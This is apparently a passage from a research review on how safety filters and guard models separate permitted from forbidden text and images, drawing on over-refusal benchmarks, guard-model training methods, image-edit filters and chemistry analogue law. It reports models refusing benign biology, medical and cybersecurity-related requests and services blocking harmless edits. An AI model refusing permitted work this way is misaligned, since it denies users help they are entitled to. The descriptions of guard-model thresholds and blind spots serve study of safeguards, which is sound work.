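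*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) combined XSTest, OR-Bench and two similar tests into one score out of 100, with higher scores meaning fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Gemini 3 scored 94.4, GPT-5 87.9 and Claude 4.5 82.3, while the older Claude 3.5 scored 67.2. Across the models tested, this score correlated at −0.39 with resistance to jailbreaks. Models that withstood more jailbreaks tended to refuse more harmless prompts, but the correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Developers can evidently improve on this trade-off, since GPT-5 did well on both measures (90.2 for jailbreak resistance). The small Gemma4-E2B did poorly on both (45.6 and 69.7).

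Some of the highest refusal rates in 2026 were triggered by a request's topic, and a test built around alarming words would miss them. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a medical question set, and 20% of those in PubMedQA, while three other models refused at most 0.4%. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate an environment in text, reports refusals on 80% of items for Fable 5 and 41% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's stated reason was nearly always a restriction on cybersecurity content. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused in about 92% of its attempts at 12 benign biology prompts. These figures are more consistent with a wide safety margin around whole subjects, of the kind Anthropic describes for its classifiers, than with a misread word.

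### What a pair of prompts can establish

If a model answers one version of a minimal pair every time and refuses the other every time, the edited words caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest, like any contrast set, can show that a model draws the line between answering and refusing in the wrong place, but cannot rule that out.

Researchers often lose part of this information when they report the results. For example, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a model that had learned to give fixed refusals. It refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76% of the unsafe ones. If every prompt had exactly one partner, the model could have handled both prompts correctly in anywhere from 67% to 76% of the pairs, and finding the actual figure would require counting the results by pair.

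A pair also needs a control, an edit of about the same size that should not change the verdict. Without one, a tester can't tell whether the model responded to the change in meaning or would have responded to any change. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a scenario about the model's own autonomy. The safety filter refused 89% of the requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first, although the choice was the same. The refusals came without a reason, so the cause is unknown. Röttger and colleagues also saw small changes of wording flip a model's answer in 2023, so they advise testers to look for patterns rather than rely on single prompts.

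A pair of requests can't measure the gap between outputs either, as the Python example showed. The labels also depend on how the test writer reads the policy, which is easy to interpret in that example but harder when an edit turns a request to explain an opinion into a request to argue for it.

### Distance from a model's own line

Counting edits shows how close two requests are to each other, but not how close either one is to the point where a particular model switches between answering and refusing. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, measure that second distance with a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. A prompt lies on a model's boundary if the model passes it half of the time, where passing means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one that sounds harmful.

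The calculation uses the Rasch model, which the statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for scoring tests. Each AI model has an ability θ, each prompt has a difficulty β, and the chance of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

If ability and difficulty are equal, the exponent is 0 and the chance is 1/2. The chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, for a model one unit above the item. It is about 88% for a model two units above and 27% for a model one unit below.

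To set the scale, Wang and colleagues ran nine openly available reference models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, 40 times each on every item. They used repeated trials because language models can answer the same prompt differently. After one trial, a prompt that a model passes half the time looks the same as one it always or never passes. Running 40 trials reduces the standard error to about 8 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%. The researchers kept an item only if at least one reference model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 harmful requests and 299 harmless ones. They then chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the pass counts, with the average ability of the nine models fixed at 0. To place a new model on the scale, a tester keeps the difficulties fixed and estimates only the model's ability.

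The scale is fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues removed one reference model at a time and recalculated, the order of the items hardly changed, and no model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.034 on either safety scale. The formula is less accurate for individual prompts. On items generated to lie near a particular model's line, its predictions typically missed the observed pass rates by 14 to 34 percentage points, compared with about 8 from chance alone. Evidently, which prompts are hard varies from model to model, and the formula can't account for this because it gives each prompt a single difficulty number.

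On this scale, Falcon-H1R-7B, one of the newly tested models, leans strongly toward refusal. After the researchers gave it extra items suited to its level, they put its ability at 3.28 for refusing harmful requests and −2.22 for answering harmless ones. On items of difficulty 0, which a reference model of average ability passes half the time, the formula gives Falcon a 96% chance of refusing the harmful request but only a 10% chance of answering the harmless one.

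If a safe prompt and an unsafe one are two words apart and both have difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 3 on both scales handles each correctly about 95% of the time, while a model with an ability of 0 gets each right only half the time. Two requests can therefore differ by a single word and both lie well away from a model's line. When a prompt lies exactly on the line, the model sometimes answers it and sometimes refuses it, so zero edits separate an answered request from a refused one.

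The two kinds of closeness are not interchangeable, because the number of edits between two requests is the same for every model, while retraining can move the line between what a model answers and what it refuses. Wang and colleagues also score harmful and harmless requests on separate scales, so subtracting one prompt's difficulty from the other's would not measure the gap between them.

### Training a model that has a filter behind it

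Developers can make the problem worse by training a model against its own guard model. They commonly reward the model for getting blocked less often. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this pushes outputs toward the blocking threshold. A response that scores just below the threshold gets through, so training does little to push scores lower. But the guard model is least reliable near its threshold, where a small error can let a harmful answer through or block a good one.

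Let *t* be the guard model's score for how unsafe an output looks, and suppose the system blocks every output that scores τ or higher. Ball and Haupt assume that as *t* rises, showing an output becomes no more valuable and blocking it becomes no less valuable. They also assume that the developer has set τ where showing and blocking are equally valuable. They prove that, under these assumptions, the value of the whole system is lowest at τ.

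Suppose that *t* is the true probability of harm, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. On average, showing the output is worth (1 − *t*) − *t* = 1 − 2*t*, and blocking it is worth 2*t* − 1. The system therefore gains 0.8 by showing the output at *t* = 0.1 or blocking it at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0.5, both choices are worth 0.

Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, rewards outputs that score far from the guard model's threshold of 0.5. The reward is a helpfulness score plus |*t* − 0.5|, where *t* is the guard model's score for how unsafe the output is. An output with a *t* of 0.45 earns a bonus of 0.05, and one with a *t* of 0.05 earns 0.45. A plainly unsafe output with a *t* of 0.95 also earns 0.45 because the guard model will reliably block it, so the method is sensible only if the guard model is always in use.

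Four small models were trained on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreak attempts and most of the rest ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 then graded what a user would have received for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and for harmfulness, where 0 is the best score. A blocked answer counted as harmless but useless.

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
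|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. The gains in helpfulness were small and statistically significant for only two models, and the largest model's slight loss was not significant. The method needs a competent guard model. The helpfulness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 2.99 to 2.10 when the guard model was about a quarter of its size and there was no separate reward for helpfulness. Ball and Haupt warn that the training could also increase any type of harm that the guard model confidently misclassifies as safe.

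Ball and Haupt compared each model before and after training. They did not compare Boundary Guidance with training a model only to avoid the filter. Their results therefore show that keeping outputs away from the filter's boundary helps, but they argue, rather than test, that ordinary training pushes outputs toward it.

### Safe requests that look harmful inside the model

Safe and harmful text can also be hard to separate inside the model. A model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and many safety methods change the representations that harmful text produces. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined these representations after four kinds of safety training. The representations of some safe items on dangerous subjects, such as a question about how a drug damages the body, were mixed in with those of harmful items. The training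 had treated these safe items as harmful too, and the models refused them.

Lu and colleagues added a training step that adjusts the model until its representations of refusals and of borderline safe answers point in unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0. A second part of the training disrupts the representations of harmful material, and a third keeps those of safe material near their original values. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. PHTest is another collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the jailbreak rate comes from one of the study's three sets of multi-turn jailbreaks.

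| Training | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Over-refusal, PHTest (%) | Jailbreak rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.8 | 13.7 | 58.5 |
| Examples of refusals | 27.2 | 57.3 | 19.5 |
| Disrupting harmful representations | 23.6 | 52.0 | 16.5 |
| X-Boundary | 8.4 | 28.7 | 16.5 |

The methods in the last two rows cut the jailbreak rate to the same level, but the model trained with X-Boundary, which separated the groups, refused about a third as many safe XSTest prompts. Much of the over-refusal was therefore avoidable, despite the similar wording. Two other models showed the same pattern. The separation may not account for all of the improvement, since X-Boundary also trains the model to preserve its handling of borderline safe examples. Even with X-Boundary, over-refusal on PHTest doubled.

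### Judging the answer instead of the request

All of these tests label the request, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training labels the output and rewards each answer by multiplying its safety score by its helpfulness score. Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of response that a model learns to choose between. It answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance without working details on restricted subjects, and, where even that would be unsafe, declines, explains why and suggests an alternative. The older policy made the model refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. The model may now describe car thieves' well-known methods in broad terms, but not give instructions that would help someone steal a car.

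The distance between permitted and forbidden outputs then depends largely on detail. An overview usually breaks the rule only if it includes specific steps or quantities, and adding those normally takes more than swapping a word or two, although Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much more. The request still matters in one situation, when a user states a clear intention to do harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it could give to someone else, so the same paragraph is permitted in one conversation and forbidden in another, and the distance between the two outputs is zero.

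OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. An automated grader sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the user's purpose was unclear). In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one with safe-completion training gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more useful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model simply refused.

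The difference between released products was larger. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious prompts. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method.

Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), is meant to achieve some of the same usefulness by changing only what the model offers when it declines, not which requests it declines.

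The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A test that records only whether an answer was unsafe would count all of these failures equally.

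## Tests on paired images and on image-editing services

Tests on text mostly compare requests, but tests on pictures can compare the images a filter is supposed to permit or block. Researchers take an image that breaks a rule, change the detail that breaks it, and check whether a guard model detects the change. SafetyPairs is a collection of image pairs made this way. Most of its original images come from the internet, not from an AI system, but a guard model would classify a generated image by the same procedure.

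### How SafetyPairs makes a pair

Helbling and colleagues began with LlavaGuard, an existing dataset that sorts images into nine categories of harm, such as violence and hate. Each unsafe image comes with a written policy and a short explanation of how the image violates it. For each unsafe image, OpenAI's GPT-4o turned a caption, the policy and the explanation into a brief editing instruction. The editing model FLUX.1 Kontext then carried out the instruction four times, each from a different random starting point.

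All the edits turn unsafe images into safe ones. A safe image can become unsafe in many ways, but an unsafe one usually has a single offending feature, such as a weapon, and the edits that removed it looked more realistic. Editing in this direction also meant the researchers never had to create a harmful image.

Editing models often change the wrong thing, so each result had to pass a consistency check. GPT-4o answered roughly five yes-or-no questions about the edited picture, some on facts that should have changed and some on facts that should not. One edit failed because it needlessly altered the look of a flag. The questions covered only concrete objects and features, not whether the picture was safe, because the benchmark tests other models on that judgement. If all four edits failed, the system wrote a new instruction and tried again, up to three times in total.

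The check rejected 72% of the edits. Team members then reviewed the rest and rejected 23% of those, leaving about 22 of every 100 edits. These gave 1,510 pairs, or 3,020 images.

Each pair sets an upper limit on the smallest edit that would move that image across the policy line. The edit in the pair was enough to do so, but nobody searched for the smallest one.

### What the guard models missed

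Helbling and colleagues tested eight models that can read images and text. Each model saw one image at a time with the policy and judged whether the image was safe. For comparison, the models also judged a balanced set of ordinary LlavaGuard images.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Accuracy, pairs (%) | Unsafe images caught, ordinary (%) | Unsafe images caught, pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
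| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 72.9 | 69.9 | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 66.9 | 63.2 | 44.5 | 37.0 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 67.9 | 64.3 | 46.8 | 37.1 |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 62.5 | 57.9 | 31.6 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.3 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 70.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 47.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.3 | 67.1 | 51.2 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 63.1 | 46.2 | 39.2 |

No model scored above 76% on either set, and the best score on the pairs was 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Every model was less accurate on the pairs, by 0.2 to 5 percentage points. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

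The most common error by far was calling both images in a pair safe, which lets the forbidden one through. The second most common was calling both unsafe, and the rarest was getting both wrong. GPT-4o caught 39.2% of the unsafe images and, by the published figures, wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones, so it judged both images correctly in somewhere between 26% and 39% of the pairs.

The published figures imply that, for seven of the eight models, the drop in accuracy came from the unsafe images. These models' error rates on the edited safe images stayed about the same or fell, even though those images look much like forbidden ones. The unsafe images are the original, unedited versions of LlavaGuard pictures that an editing model managed to make safe by changing one detail. The models probably missed more of them because a violation confined to a small part of the picture is easier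 to overlook, although the mix of categories may also differ between the two sets.

### Similar images and wrong answers

The study's most important result concerns how close the two images in a pair are. The language model inside this type of guard model receives only the numbers an encoder produces from each image, so it has little information for telling two images apart when their numbers are nearly the same.

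Helbling and colleagues used CLIP, the encoder inside LLaVA 1.5, to calculate the cosine similarity of the two images in each pair. For comparison, they matched ordinary LlavaGuard images with the most similar image that had the opposite label. The SafetyPairs pairs were more similar on average. LLaVA 1.5 was more likely to misjudge pairs with higher similarity.

This is direct evidence that models make more errors when the gap between two pictures is smaller, provided the gap is measured in the model's own encoding. Part of this link is logically necessary, because a model whose encoder gave both pictures identical numbers would have to give them the same verdict, which is an extreme case of over-invariance.

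The evidence comes from one model, LLaVA 1.5, released in 2023, and its own encoder. Helbling and colleagues did not test the link on the other seven models or check whether the closest pairs were harder for some other reason, such as a symbol whose meaning the model didn't know. LLaVA 1.5 is also the model whose overall accuracy hardly fell on the pairs, because it missed more of the unsafe images but wrongly flagged nearly as many fewer of the safe ones.

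The researchers trained simple classifiers on between 2 and 32 images per class, using representations from four encoders. Adding edited safe versions of the unsafe images to the training data improved the classifiers' results on LlavaGuard images outside that data. An unsafe image and its safe version differ in little besides the unsafe detail, so the classifier has fewer irrelevant features to learn.

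### The same pictures under different rules

Each picture in SafetyPairs has one label, which is valid only if the rules stay the same. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same pictures under different rules. They built a benchmark, SafeEditBench, of about 60 pairs by editing unsafe LlavaGuard images with Google's Nano Banana, in some cases replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled every image under five policies written by Gemini. None of the images are unsafe under the loosest policy, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss.

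The distance between the two pictures in a pair is the same under all five policies, but the gap between permitted and forbidden pictures depends on the policy. If a policy forbids weapons, it permits the picture of the camera but not the picture of the weapon. If it permits both, the nearest forbidden picture is outside the pair, and under the loosest policy the collection may contain no forbidden pictures.

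A guard model that followed its policy would change its verdicts when the policy changed. QwenGuard-7B, trained on LlavaGuard data, called only 16.1% of the images safe under the policy that permitted all of them. Llama Guard, by contrast, had apparently learned to call almost everything safe, whatever the policy. It scored 100% under the loosest policy but 0 under three of the other four, where it did not catch a single unsafe image.

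Training made this rigidity worse in some cases. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples labelled under the loosest policy, it approved everything. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised its score under that policy from 70.3 to 84.4 but lowered its accuracy under the loosest policy from 47.5% to 40.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded verdicts that matched the stated policy, mostly avoided such collapses.

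Adding edited pairs to the training data helped again, but only slightly. The model averaged 48.7 across the five policies before this training, 45.6 after reinforcement learning on ordinary LlavaGuard images, and 49.4 when the training data included edited pairs.

For every policy except the loosest, these are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe images a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Under the strictest policy, a filter that blocked every image would score about 74, more than the untrained model's 70.3, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is applying the policy. Failures under the loosest policy are easier to interpret because any alarm is a mistake. Some of the five policies are also deliberately strange, and a company's real revisions would usually be smaller.

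### Instructions and pictures in editing services

An editing service has to evaluate the uploaded picture and the instruction together. Instructions like "blur the face" and "brighten the image" are usually harmless, but whether the result is acceptable depends on what the picture shows.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences with the EditSafetyBench benchmark. They took 330 safe and 330 unsafe images, split evenly across 11 risk categories. Unlike SafetyPairs, the benchmark avoids borderline cases. The researchers scored candidate images with OpenAI's moderation tool and kept the lowest-scoring safe images and the highest-scoring unsafe ones.

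They combined every image with the same nine instructions, making 5,940 requests. Three instructions were neutral, such as to improve the quality or crop the picture. Three would reduce the risk, for example by obscuring harmful details, and three asked for something unsafe. Because the wording was identical for safe and unsafe images, any difference between the two groups had to come from the pictures.

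The four systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, an Alibaba editing service, and Qwen-Image-Edit, the open model behind that service. The researchers ran Qwen-Image-Edit on their own computers. The table shows the share of requests that each system blocked, counting persistent errors on Alibaba's service as blocks.

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini (%) | GPT (%) | Qwen service (%) | Qwen, run locally (%) |
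|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Safe | Unsafe intent | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe intent | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 | 0 |

Across safe and unsafe images combined, Gemini refused 87.1% of edits with unsafe intent and GPT refused 81.6%. Gemini refused only 24.2% of neutral edits to unsafe images, and GPT refused 22.4%.

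The instruction's wording affected refusals far more than the image did. With a safe image, switching from a neutral instruction to an unsafe one raised Gemini's refusal rate by 76 percentage points. Switching to an unsafe image while keeping the neutral instruction raised it by less than 14 points. When the instruction was unsafe, changing the image shifted the refusal rate by only 0.4 points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT. Yet OpenAI's moderation tool gave a higher average risk score to unsafe images with neutral instructions than to safe images with unsafe instructions.

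Single words may explain some of this. GPT refused one of the unsafe instructions every time but carried out another in a third of cases, even though the moderation tool scored the two texts the same. Yang, Wu and colleagues suspect that a keyword triggered the refusals. That would resemble how language models overreact to alarming words in XSTest.

The Qwen service doesn't fit the pattern. Its block rate rose by about 10 points when the picture was unsafe but by less than one point when the instruction was unsafe, although the researchers read its results as a weaker form of text filtering. Nearly half of its blocks on unsafe pictures involved sexual images. Since the locally run model blocked nothing, the service's limited filtering must come from software around the model.

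Sexual content was the main exception for Gemini and GPT as well. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe images in this category and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones, while GPT allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. In the hate category, GPT allowed slightly more edits to unsafe images (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). Yang, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to nudity detectors, which companies have used for more than a decade. Nudity is usually visible in the picture itself, while the meaning of a hateful or political image often depends on context. The services can evidently take the picture into account when they have a good detector for what it shows.

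Both services were also more likely to block harmless edits to a safe picture if it resembled a risky one. When the researchers repeated the test with 200 everyday photographs unrelated to any category of risk, Gemini blocked 3.6% of the harmless edits, compared with about 11% for the benchmark's safe images. GPT blocked 0.7% and 7%, respectively. The services also blocked about a fifth of the attempts to make unsafe images less harmful.

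It is debatable whether a service should refuse a neutral edit to an unsafe image. Brightening a violent photograph adds no new violence, but it may make the picture more effective when someone shares it. Yang, Wu and colleagues counted refusal as the better response but acknowledged the disagreement. They also recorded only whether the service returned a picture, so the low refusal rates do not measure how often the outputs were harmful. The rates do show how little the uploaded image influenced the decision to refuse.

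SafetyPairs, SafeEditBench and EditSafetyBench all measure errors on ordinary input, not resistance to jailbreaks. Nobody disguised a request or searched for an image that would get past a filter. A system that confuses similar pictures may also be easier to jailbreak, but these tests don't show that.

OpenAI's newer products have safeguards that the version in the benchmark may not have had. The company's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test on 685 rule-breaking images, which the model had generated from prompts designed to elicit them. The check on images would have caught more of these (87.3%) than the check on prompts (77.2%), and the two together would have caught 96.1%.

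For the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes analysing the uploaded image and the prompt together to detect malicious edits, the kind of joint judgement that EditSafetyBench found lacking. On OpenAI's own adversarial prompts, the user saw an unsafe image 1.09% of the time with the main 2.5 model and 1.64% of the time with its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI did not publish separate results for edits to uploaded pictures, so the effect of the combined analysis on neutral edits is unknown.

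### When nothing in the picture differs

Detectors for sexual content recognise nudity, but the rule often depends on consent. The same intimate photograph of an adult can be permitted if that person agreed to share it and forbidden if they did not. The visual difference between the two cases is then zero, so no amount of training can enable a guard model to tell them apart from the image alone.

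Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, examine this problem in the law of England and Wales and of the United States. They define non-consensual intimate imagery as intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult, produced or shared without that person's consent. An investigator may be unable to tell whether a generated image shows a real person or an invented one, and the legal category depends on the answer.

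Identity is at least partly visible in an image, since an edited photograph of a real person usually preserves the likeness. A fully generated face is harder to judge because it may resemble a real face from the training data by accident or only in part. Mai and colleagues report that existing guidance has no threshold for how close the resemblance must be. Research on six systems for synthetic faces found matches with real people in the training data, but some contained no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed about others. Even a perfect match would not show whether the person had consented.

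Age raises a related difficulty. The most widely accepted international definition of a child is a person under eighteen, but for real people close to that age, an image may not show whether they are under eighteen, and a document may be the only evidence. Sexual images of children, however, are always forbidden, regardless of consent. As *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) points out, companies can therefore compare uploads with databases of known illegal images of children. A similar database for adults is much harder to compile, because image data does not automatically record whether the person consented.

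In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) identified 1,526 public conversations on X in which the chatbot Grok had produced a sexualised image of someone at a user's request. Here too, the researchers could not establish consent from the pictures, so they looked at how users referred to the person shown. In 57 conversations the users presented themselves as that person, and in the other 1,469 they referred to someone else. The researchers conclude that most of the images were probably non-consensual, but they call the wording only a proxy. A user can falsely claim to be the person shown, and the person shown may have agreed to someone else's request. When three of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed even on whether the picture showed a real person.

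Useful clues about consent often lie outside the image. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025), a study of the discussion site Reddit, found signs of non-consensual sharing in the text of posts, such as a remark that the subject did not know about the post. Companies can also ask users for information that the image lacks. Sora, a video app that OpenAI has since withdrawn, required users to attest that they had consent before uploading images of people, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. An attestation gives the service grounds to act, but a user who intends to abuse a photograph can lie.

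The problem extends beyond sexual images. Clinics can use editing models to preview the results of cosmetic surgery, and *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) warns that the same capability is harmful when someone uses it on a photograph of a person who has not consented. It recommends that any such service verify the subject's authorisation. In other cases, the harm depends on what people do with a picture. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven image generators on requests for images that may look harmless but could serve a harmful purpose. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and the highest refusal rate was 5.38%.

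A developer who can't verify consent can still forbid every sexualised edit of a photograph that appears to show a real person. A filter can apply this rule from the picture alone, although it can be difficult to determine whether the person looks real and whether the edit is sexual. The rule also blocks adults who want to make such edits to pictures of themselves.

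## Chemistry, where similar structures can behave very differently

Two molecules that differ by a few atoms usually have similar effects on the body, but occasionally one is hundreds of times as potent as the other. Counting shared features is therefore an unreliable way to decide whether a rule about effects should treat two molecules alike. A molecule's structure does determine how it acts on the body, whereas a photograph may not show the fact that makes it permitted or forbidden, such as consent. A filter that perfectly predicted effects from structure could at least tell a harmless molecule from a poisonous one, but chemists can't make predictions that accurate.

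### Activity cliffs

Chemists call a pair of similar molecules with very different potency an *activity cliff*. *Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving factor Xa, a protein that helps blood to clot and a common target of blood-thinning drugs. Two compounds that block the protein are identical except that one has an extra oxygen atom, and that one blocks it almost a thousand times as strongly. A small change can have such an effect if it alters the molecule's shape or how it attaches to the protein.

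To find cliffs systematically, researchers search databases for *matched molecular pairs*, which are pairs of compounds that share a core and differ at one site. Dablander and colleagues required the core to have at least twice as many non-hydrogen atoms as either of the parts that differ. They called a pair a cliff if one compound was at least 100 times as potent as the other. The table shows how many they found for three medical targets.

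| Target | Relevance | Matched pairs | Cliffs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine receptor D2 | Antipsychotic drugs | 35,484 | 461 | 1.3% |
| Factor Xa | Blood thinners | 21,292 | 1,896 | 8.9% |
| Main protease of the COVID-19 virus | Antiviral drugs | 12,594 | 521 | 4.1% |

Most small changes therefore have modest effects, and the share that produces a cliff depends heavily on the target. These compounds come from drug research, where chemists make many variants of promising ones, so the shares may not hold for molecules in general.

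Cliffs matter here because many rules about chemicals concern their effects, such as toxicity or potential for abuse. Both molecules may be legal, so a cliff is not itself a gap between permitted and forbidden outputs. But if changing one or two atoms can alter potency a thousandfold, no fixed amount of structural change is safe to ignore everywhere. A filter that ignored small changes would be over-invariant near a cliff, but making it react to all of them would leave it over-sensitive nearly everywhere else.

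### Prediction near a cliff

A filter could try to predict a molecule's effects instead of relying on similarity. Dablander and colleagues tested nine prediction models and found that they missed many cliffs when neither compound's potency was known. The models did much better when they had the measured potency of one compound in the pair.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the errors of five newer models grow near cliffs in *When Molecular Similarity Works*. They sorted test molecules into four groups by how sharply their properties differed from those of related molecules in the training data. They then divided the average error in the group with the sharpest differences by the average error in the group with the smallest. A ratio of 1 would mean that cliffs made no difference.

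The most useful results are for lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in a fatty liquid instead of water. The ratio ranged from 1.37 to 1.79 across the five models, so errors were roughly 40% to 80% larger near cliffs. For solubility in water, the ratio ranged from 1.07 to 1.39. A third dataset gave mixed results (0.72 to 1.25), but it had only 67 test molecules.

The ratios in a much bigger dataset of electronic properties ranged from 1.15 to 2.60, the largest in the study. The pairs in that dataset had average Tanimoto similarities of only 0.04 to 0.11, compared with 0.66 to 0.78 for the lipophilicity pairs, on a scale where 1 means that two molecules share every listed feature. Most of the electronic-property pairs were hardly alike, so the extra error there is weak evidence about cliffs.

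Some of the extra error is avoidable. When Hu and colleagues gave cliff-prone molecules more weight in training, the ratios for lipophilicity fell to between 1.12 and 1.25, and the average error over all molecules also fell. None of the properties in the study measures toxicity, so the figures for a safety filter could be better or worse.

Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, asked whether a model can find cliffs before anyone has tested the molecule. The study used 25 million matched pairs for 50 biological targets. Because replacing a large part of a molecule tends to have a large effect, Cuccarese divided each change in potency by the size of the part that changed. The model ranked the positions on each molecule by the likelihood that a small change there would have a disproportionate effect.

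A typical molecule had four positions to choose from. The model put the most cliff-prone one first 53% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. A chemist who followed its ranking would test 2.1 positions on average before finding the right one, instead of 3.1. But the model could not reliably predict which type of change would have the largest effect at a given position. For molecules with unfamiliar cores, its rankings of the possible changes were worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.31 between predicted and actual effects.

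These figures describe rankings rather than the size of errors, so they are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues. They suggest that software can partly predict where on a molecule a small edit matters, but the result of a particular edit often remains unknown until someone measures it.

### Laws that draw the line by likeness

Lawmakers had to deal with small chemical changes long before AI developers did. If a law bans only the exact molecules on a list, a manufacturer can alter one slightly and sell the result. Lawmakers have responded by banning whole families of molecules, or anything sufficiently similar to a listed one.

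The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, that determine what inspectors monitor. Some entries name one chemical, and others cover a family, meaning every molecule with a given core and any of a stated range of attachments. A family entry sets a precise line, because a chemist can check whether a molecule fits the description. But some members of the family may be more dangerous than others, and molecules outside it may also be harmful.

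The convention bans any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) points out that newly invented chemicals would therefore still count as chemical weapons if someone used them as weapons. Because the rule depends on purpose, altering a molecule does not get around the ban, but the same substance can be legal in one person's hands and illegal in another's. There is no structural difference between the two cases, just as there was none between photographs that differ only in consent.

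United States drug law can control substances as a family or by their similarity to a listed drug. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses*, the government placed several thousand substances related to fentanyl under temporary control as a single class, and that control was due to last until March 31, 2025. For drugs that no list or class covers, federal law has a separate category, the *controlled substance analogue*. Its definition refers to a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest lists, and to an actual or intended effect that is substantially similar to or greater than that drug's.

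Whether a substance must meet both parts of this definition matters a great deal near an activity cliff. The Congressional Research Service joins the two parts with "or", but the Second Circuit federal appeals court, in *United States v. Requena* (2020), published by Justia, describes analogues as similar in both chemical and pharmacological properties. A molecule that resembles a banned drug but has no comparable effect, actual or intended, is legal if the law requires both parts and illegal if structure alone is enough.

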